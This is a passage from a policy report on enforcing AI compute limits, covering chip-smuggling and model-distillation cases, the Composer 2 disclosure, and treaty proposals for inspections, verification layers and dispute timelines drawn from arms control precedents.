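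The 2026 indictment that describes replica servers with false serial-number stickers involves a far larger sum. Prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder. They allege that a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that the defendants diverted at least $510 million worth to China in a few weeks in 2025. Super Micro, which was not a defendant, said that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating with investigators. The indictment is weaker evidence than a guilty plea because it is an accusation.

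Nvidia's public position changed as the cases accumulated. In May 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026, he told a Senate hearing that he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, December 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and Newsweek reported that a Justice Department official had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. The testimony matters because Nvidia's cooperation would make chip tracking much easier. It also suggests that the prosecutions stopped particular networks without ending the trade.

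### Distillation: named laboratories and banned accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using its Claude models to train their own. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, split very unevenly among the three developers.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
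| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 1% of the total. Grouping the three makes DeepSeek's alleged campaign look larger than it is in Anthropic's figures.

Anthropic said it had linked the accounts to the developers through internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. It matched some of the metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. This would be strong evidence if outsiders could examine it, but Anthropic, which competes with the accused developers, did not publish the underlying logs. Usage records also show only that somebody collected the answers, not that anyone trained a model on them.

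OpenAI made a similar accusation the same month in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. The company said that users of accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, including by routing requests through other companies. The three developers Anthropic had named did not immediately answer reporters' requests for comment.

The companies could act without waiting for a court because they control access to their models. Anthropic banned accounts, tightened its identity checks and built new tools to recognise distillation. But it also described resellers that ran large networks of accounts, one with more than 20,000 at once, and replaced each account Anthropic banned. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Bans make it harder to collect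 answers, but they do not recover the answers a developer already has or undo any training on them.

Government action has been slower and less specific. In April 2026, the White House science office accused Chinese organisations of distilling American models on an industrial scale and promised to share information with American developers. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusation. Anthropic's terms of service forbid using Claude to build a competing model, but a breach of contract is a weak basis for action against a company in another country. Neither accusation was based on a treaty or a law specifically against distillation.

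### Composer 2: acknowledgement within days

A dispute over a coding product ended much faster. In March 2026, the American company Cursor released Composer 2, a coding model, without mentioning in its announcement that it was built on another company's model. A developer who examined the product's network traffic soon found a model identifier containing an abbreviation of "Kimi K2.5", an open-weight model from Moonshot AI.

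An identifier alone is not conclusive, because an engineer could have left it there by mistake or chosen it for some other reason. Within days, however, Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 had started from Kimi K2.5. One of its founders said it was a mistake not to have credited the base model, and the company said it would do so in future. According to Cursor, about a quarter of the compute behind the final model went into Kimi K2.5 and the rest into Cursor's own training. A monitor that assumed Cursor had trained the whole model would have overestimated the company's training compute by about a third.

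There may have been no violation to remedy. Some observers thought Cursor had breached Kimi K2.5's licence, which requires very large commercial products to display the model's name. But Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said Cursor had access through an authorised partnership with a hosting company. Cursor kept selling the product, and nothing changed except what its customers knew about the model.

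### What separated the outcomes

The table measures delay from the start of the conduct to the first important official decision or public acknowledgement.

| Case | Delay | Link to a named party | Legal duty | What happened to the conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis turbines | 13 months, to the permit | Strong, from public announcements and xAI's own application | Disputed | Fell from 35 turbines to 12 while a second plant grew nearby |
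| Southaven turbines | 15 months, to the October ruling | Strong, from property records and emails | Disputed, though a court has rejected the "mobile" exemption | Grew from 18 turbines to 57 |
| Hao Global's chips | About 12 months, to the guilty plea | Strong, from payments, false papers and the plea | Clear | Stopped for this network, but not for smuggling in general |
| Distillation of Claude | Unclear, though Anthropic caught MiniMax during its campaign | Fairly strong, but only Anthropic can check the records | Mainly contractual | Bans closed accounts, and resellers opened new ones |
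| Composer 2 | Days | Conclusive once Cursor confirmed it | Possible licence condition | Cursor disclosed the original model and kept its product |

These differences appear to come from the law and the authorities' willingness to enforce it, not from the quality of the detection. The turbine counts in Southaven were about as good as overhead evidence can be, yet they led to slower and weaker remedies than the shipping papers and bank transfers did in Texas. The Texas exports were plainly illegal, and the investigating agency wanted to prosecute. In Southaven, the state regulator thought the turbines were legal, and the federal government tried to stop the people who disagreed from going to court.

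The Composer 2 case shows that a company may correct the record quickly without enforcement when it loses little by admitting the truth. Monitors of secret training runs have little reason to expect the same, since an operator who admitted to one might lose the model. The cases are also a biased sample, because they became public only after someone detected something and persuaded others to take notice. They cannot show what share of violations goes undetected, or how often a well-founded accusation has no effect.

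In the turbine cases, xAI's defence depended on whether equipment on trailers counted as a power plant. An operator facing a limit on compute could make similar arguments about rented chips, temporary clusters or a run split between buildings. A rule that settled those questions in advance, and applied to everything a company and its subsidiaries controlled, would leave less to argue about after detection. Applied to the turbines, such a rule would have treated Memphis and Southaven as one operation, with 30 turbines in October 2025 and many more the following summer.

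## Treaty proposals and arms control precedents on answering a violation

A treaty on AI training would have to set out what happens between a suspicious reading and a finding of breach, because a single reading rarely proves a violation. A power meter may have picked up a permitted training run, and a missing chip may have gone for repair. In the usual arms control sequence, the monitor asks for an explanation, inspects the site if the answer is unsatisfactory, and takes the evidence to a body that both sides have accepted as judge. Governments then respond in proportion to the violation.

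### Who asks, inspects and judges

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements don't explain how to decide whether a violation occurred. Wasil and colleagues include challenge inspections, which a monitor can call at short notice when it suspects a violation, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. They leave disputes and penalties to later research, though they suggest that small-scale chip smuggling deserves a milder response than an illegal training run. Scher and Thiergart also leave out enforcement. Koopmanschap and Barten found challenge inspections in six of the eight proposals they compared, but did not examine the institutions that would rule on the results.

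Two proposals go further. Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous evidence in increasing order of severity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty, would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, set deadlines, and create a council to rule on disputes.

| Step | Baker and colleagues | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | A request for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts | The accused country acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and explains within five days |
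| Inspection | Heavier sampling and more interviews at the suspect site, then more intrusive checks | Access within 24 hours of the council's decision, at most 20 times a year in any country |
| Judgement | No particular body | An executive council, at first only the United States and China |
| Response | A temporary shutdown during the investigation, or a partial penalty | Extra monitoring, surrender of chips or sanctions, with sabotage or military attack as a last resort |

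The draft treaty borrows much of this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives members ten days to answer a request for clarification. The draft's main flaw is that the council can order a challenge inspection only by consensus, so while the United States and China are the only members, each could block an inspection of its own territory. The other country could then impose sanctions or appeal to the UN Security Council, where both have a veto. In an emergency, that country could attack the data centre, and the council would review the attack afterwards. Taking away the accused country's vote would fix this, but both governments might then refuse to sign.

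A finding of breach also has to establish whether a company acted alone or with its government's support. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their territory. If a government then failed to report a violation it should have noticed, that would suggest it was complicit.

### A run of weeks and a dispute of months

Suppose an operator secretly starts a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, the run takes 29 days. The monitor detects it after one day, which was long enough for the simulated power test to catch most disguised runs. The table follows the draft treaty's deadlines. It also assumes that the council takes two days to order an inspection, and that the inspection and ruling take ten more days.

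| Event | Day | Share of the run complete |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects the run | 1 | 3% |
| The run passes the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 | 10% |
| The explanation is due | 6 | 21% |
| Inspectors enter the site | 9 | 31% |
| The council rules | 19 | 66% |
| The run ends | 29 | 100% |

The run passes the legal limit three days before the operator's government has to explain it. The council could still stop the run before it finished, but only if nobody delayed the process. If the dispute took three months, the ruling would come about two months after the run ended, and by then the operator could have completed two more runs of the same size. The dispute could also take longer, since the first important court ruling on xAI's turbines in Southaven took 15 months.

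A temporary shutdown would therefore matter more than a quick verdict. If the treaty let the monitor demand one as soon as the explanation proved unsatisfactory, the run would stop at 21%. An innocent operator would lose time but little work, because developers save checkpoints and can resume from them. At $2 an hour per chip, a price Baker and colleagues use, 10,000 idle chips would cost about $6 million between day 6 and day 19. If the accuser had to pay this after a false alarm, it would have good reason not to abuse the power.

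### Six layers of evidence

Governments will be more willing to order a shutdown if several kinds of evidence agree. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which, if fully developed, could help answer all the monitor's questions about declared and hidden computing.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Rivals may distrust the chipmaker, and operators may have to replace older chips |
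| Network taps | Data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | An estimate of total work, to compare with reruns of declared samples | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Deliberate reports from staff | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions and accidental disclosures | Staff may lie convincingly |
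| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check it |

Several layers of verification give the monitor more than one way to answer the same question, which makes it harder for a cheat to exploit a weakness in any one layer. If six layers each had a 50% chance of exposing an undeclared cluster, and their failures were independent, the chance of all six missing it would be 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%.

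The argument fails when one weakness affects several layers. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that if developers could train a dangerous model across thousands of consumer devices, they would undermine all three technical layers, because those layers monitor specialised AI chips. In the example, this would leave only the three human layers, and the detection rate would fall to 88%. If the operator also used a team so small and loyal that each human layer had only a 10% chance of success, the rate would fall to 27%. Nobody has measured how independent the layers are.

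Layers can also strengthen one another. An operator that wanted to defeat the security features in its chips would need engineers to find a flaw or tamper with the hardware, and any of those engineers might talk. The human layers are therefore useful even if the staff who know about the training itself keep quiet.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Human sources need no new technology, so governments could start using them soon after an agreement. Their value depends heavily on how many people know about the violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting the violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 30 people, it would be 26%. A government could choose those 30 for their loyalty and watch them closely. AI agents that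 take over research work would also make small teams more practical.

Wasil and colleagues cite an American financial case as a precedent. In 2016, three whistleblowers revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money, which led to a $415 million settlement and $83 million in rewards. The case shows that money and legal protection can help expose a company's misconduct, but a state has far more power to scare its citizens into silence. The draft treaty would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, which nuclear safeguards do not provide, but they would still have to get out of the country.

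Regular meetings between monitors and staff would help, since employees could speak up without first finding a safe way to make contact. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to a narrow list so that staff did not reveal trade secrets. They note that better lie detectors could make interviews more reliable, but recommend against developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

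National intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the suspect country's consent, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from them. But an intelligence agency may refuse to show a treaty council how it obtained its evidence, and countries without strong agencies of their own would have to trust those that do.

### Three inspections or seven

Governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept, however good the evidence is. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete ban would have required inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven. More inspections would have given more assurance but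 also more opportunities for spying.

Science could not settle how many inspections were enough. If there had been 70 ambiguous tremors a year and inspectors had chosen among them at random, seven inspections would have had a 10% chance of reaching the site of a single secret test, and three would have had about a 4% chance. Inspectors could have improved these odds by picking the most suspicious tremors, but some risk would have remained with either number. Daley calls both seven and three political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but not underground.

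An AI treaty could run into the same problem. The draft treaty allows 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. The simulated power test for whole data centres would produce about 55 false alarms a year at 100 sites. Even if the monitor used all 20 inspections on false alarms, it would have to resolve about 35 others through explanations alone, and it would have no inspections left for real violations.

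Better measurement can make such disputes easier to settle. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits this Joint Verification Experiment with helping arms control agreements progress. Rivals could similarly test power meters or network taps together in a working data centre before either side had to rely on them.

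### When inspectors find a breach and nothing changes

Detecting North Korea's violations did not bring lasting compliance. In 1992, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found evidence that the country had produced plutonium more often than it had declared. After receiving intelligence about undeclared activity, the agency demanded a special inspection in February 1993. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency reported the country to the Security Council that April. An agreement with the United States froze the plutonium programme from 1994 to 2002, but North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

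The inspectors did their job, and the case reached the Security Council within two months of North Korea's refusal to let them into the site. But the agency could not force entry, and no government found a response that permanently changed North Korea's policy.

Iraq had much less power to resist after losing the Gulf War in 1991, and the United Nations set up a special commission to oversee the destruction of its most dangerous weapons. Even so, the dispute lasted seven years, and according to the draft treaty's commentary, Iraq's failure to comply with the inspections eventually led to a bombing campaign in 1998.

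### What carries over to AI

Inspectors can count AI chips and compare them with a declared list, as they can with missiles. The START I nuclear treaty involved hundreds of inspections in its first few years, and its successor, New START, allowed each side 18 a year. Russian and American officers entered each other's military bases under these treaties, so rivals can accept intrusive inspections if they want the agreement enough.

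Data centres differ from missile bases because nearly everything they do is lawful. Finding an undeclared missile may be enough to prove a violation, but busy chips in a data centre could be processing customers' questions. Chemical plants are a closer comparison. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects factories that make toxic chemicals for ordinary industry, and adjusts the inspections to the risk posed by each chemical. Its inspectors can examine the equipment and the product, whereas an AI inspector can examine the chips but needs records or reruns of the work to learn what they computed.

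Software also makes violations harder to reverse. Inspectors who watch a country cut up a missile know that it is gone, but when they order an operator to delete a forbidden model, somebody may already have copied the weights onto a few drives. Seizing the training cluster would prevent another run but would not recover any copies. Stopping a run early is therefore much more valuable than punishing the operator afterwards.

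The pace is also different. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon 13 years after refusing the inspection, which gave diplomats time for negotiations, sanctions and a temporary freeze. In the example above, the forbidden model is finished 28 days after detection.

Nuclear rivals often accepted limits because neither expected to gain a decisive advantage. Daley doubts that this will always hold for AI. If a lead of a few months could give one country lasting dominance, that country would have little reason to let others monitor it. Daley therefore considers a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance but remain free to carry them out. Such a deal would make surprises less likely.

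### The secrecy objection

Sceptics argue that a monitor cannot be confident of compliance without also learning things the operator has good reason to hide. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use this trade-off to explain why arms control is so rare. An inspector who confirms that a data centre is following the rules may also learn how its owner trains models, or where it is vulnerable to attack. Limiting the inspector's access protects these secrets but leaves more doubt about compliance. Better AI tools could make this worse, because they would help inspectors both detect violations and extract secrets from the same data.

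One technical reply is to use the guarded rooms and secure chips described earlier, which would do much to meet the objection, but none of them is ready for use between rival governments. The escalating steps that Baker and colleagues propose reduce the problem somewhat, because inspectors would see more only when they had grounds for suspicion, though a dishonest accuser might invent those grounds to get inside.

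AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments need not wait for this technology. It proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with physical access and permission to read internal messages, code and usage logs. It acknowledges that the inspectors would learn trade secrets, but argues that rival states can already steal most of these through spies, hackers and staff who change jobs.

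Inspectors with this much access could probably catch most violations inside a known company. The claim that they would reveal little new is less convincing, because a spy may obtain only part of a method, months late, while an inspector could read all of it as soon as an employee wrote it down. The leading country would lose the most, and its agreement is the hardest to win.

A monitor from a country with no leading AI company would have less use for any secrets it learned. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* recommends Australia for this role but notes that China might not regard an American ally as neutral. Baker and colleagues add that an outside body would take longer to set up and lack the intelligence services of a major power.

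### Proving that nothing is hidden

Another objection is that no search can prove the absence of a secret cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Most of these 4.5 million chips are presumably in ordinary use, but 10,000 of them, about 0.2%, would be enough for the 29-day run in the timing example.

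Supporters can answer that a treaty needs only a high enough chance of detection that a government would expect to be caught, and that human sources add to that chance even where satellites fail. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that if monitors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden stocks only once, when the treaty began.

Smaller clusters are harder to find, so a treaty becomes harder to enforce as its limit falls. The draft treaty would require countries to declare every cluster larger than 16 H100s. Its commentary says that clusters of 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, that 1,000 is unclear, and that fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s would pass the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, so a cluster that might escape detection could break the treaty's central rule.

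Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced AI projects while societies prepare defences. They do not expect it to hold back a given level of AI capability forever, because better chips and algorithms keep reducing the resources needed to reach that level.

### Where governments stand in late 2026

All of these procedures remain proposals. According to the 2025 draft treaty, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to accept a halt. Pressure for some kind of agreement has grown since then. AI Frontiers reported that on 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called on the American government to support international work on the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. The employees asked for the means to verify a slowdown, which is a much smaller step than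 agreeing to one.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged the United States and China to begin creating more time for AI safety at a meeting planned for September. On 23 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, briefed the UN Security Council at a meeting on AI and international security.

China already requires developers to register and test their models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and this system could supply some of the declarations a treaty would need. But registration with a developer's own government gives a rival no way to check the entries. Carnegie argues for exchanges between the two countries on testing and safety, which would be far less demanding than inspections.

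Smaller countries have begun to build relevant institutions, though not yet to verify AI agreements. Australia announced an AI Safety Institute in December 2025, with A$29.9 million in funding over four years. Australia also has an experienced office for nuclear and chemical verification. The Lowy Institute notes that the AI Safety Institute has no explicit mandate to verify agreements, the verification office's remit does not include AI, and nothing connects the two bodies.
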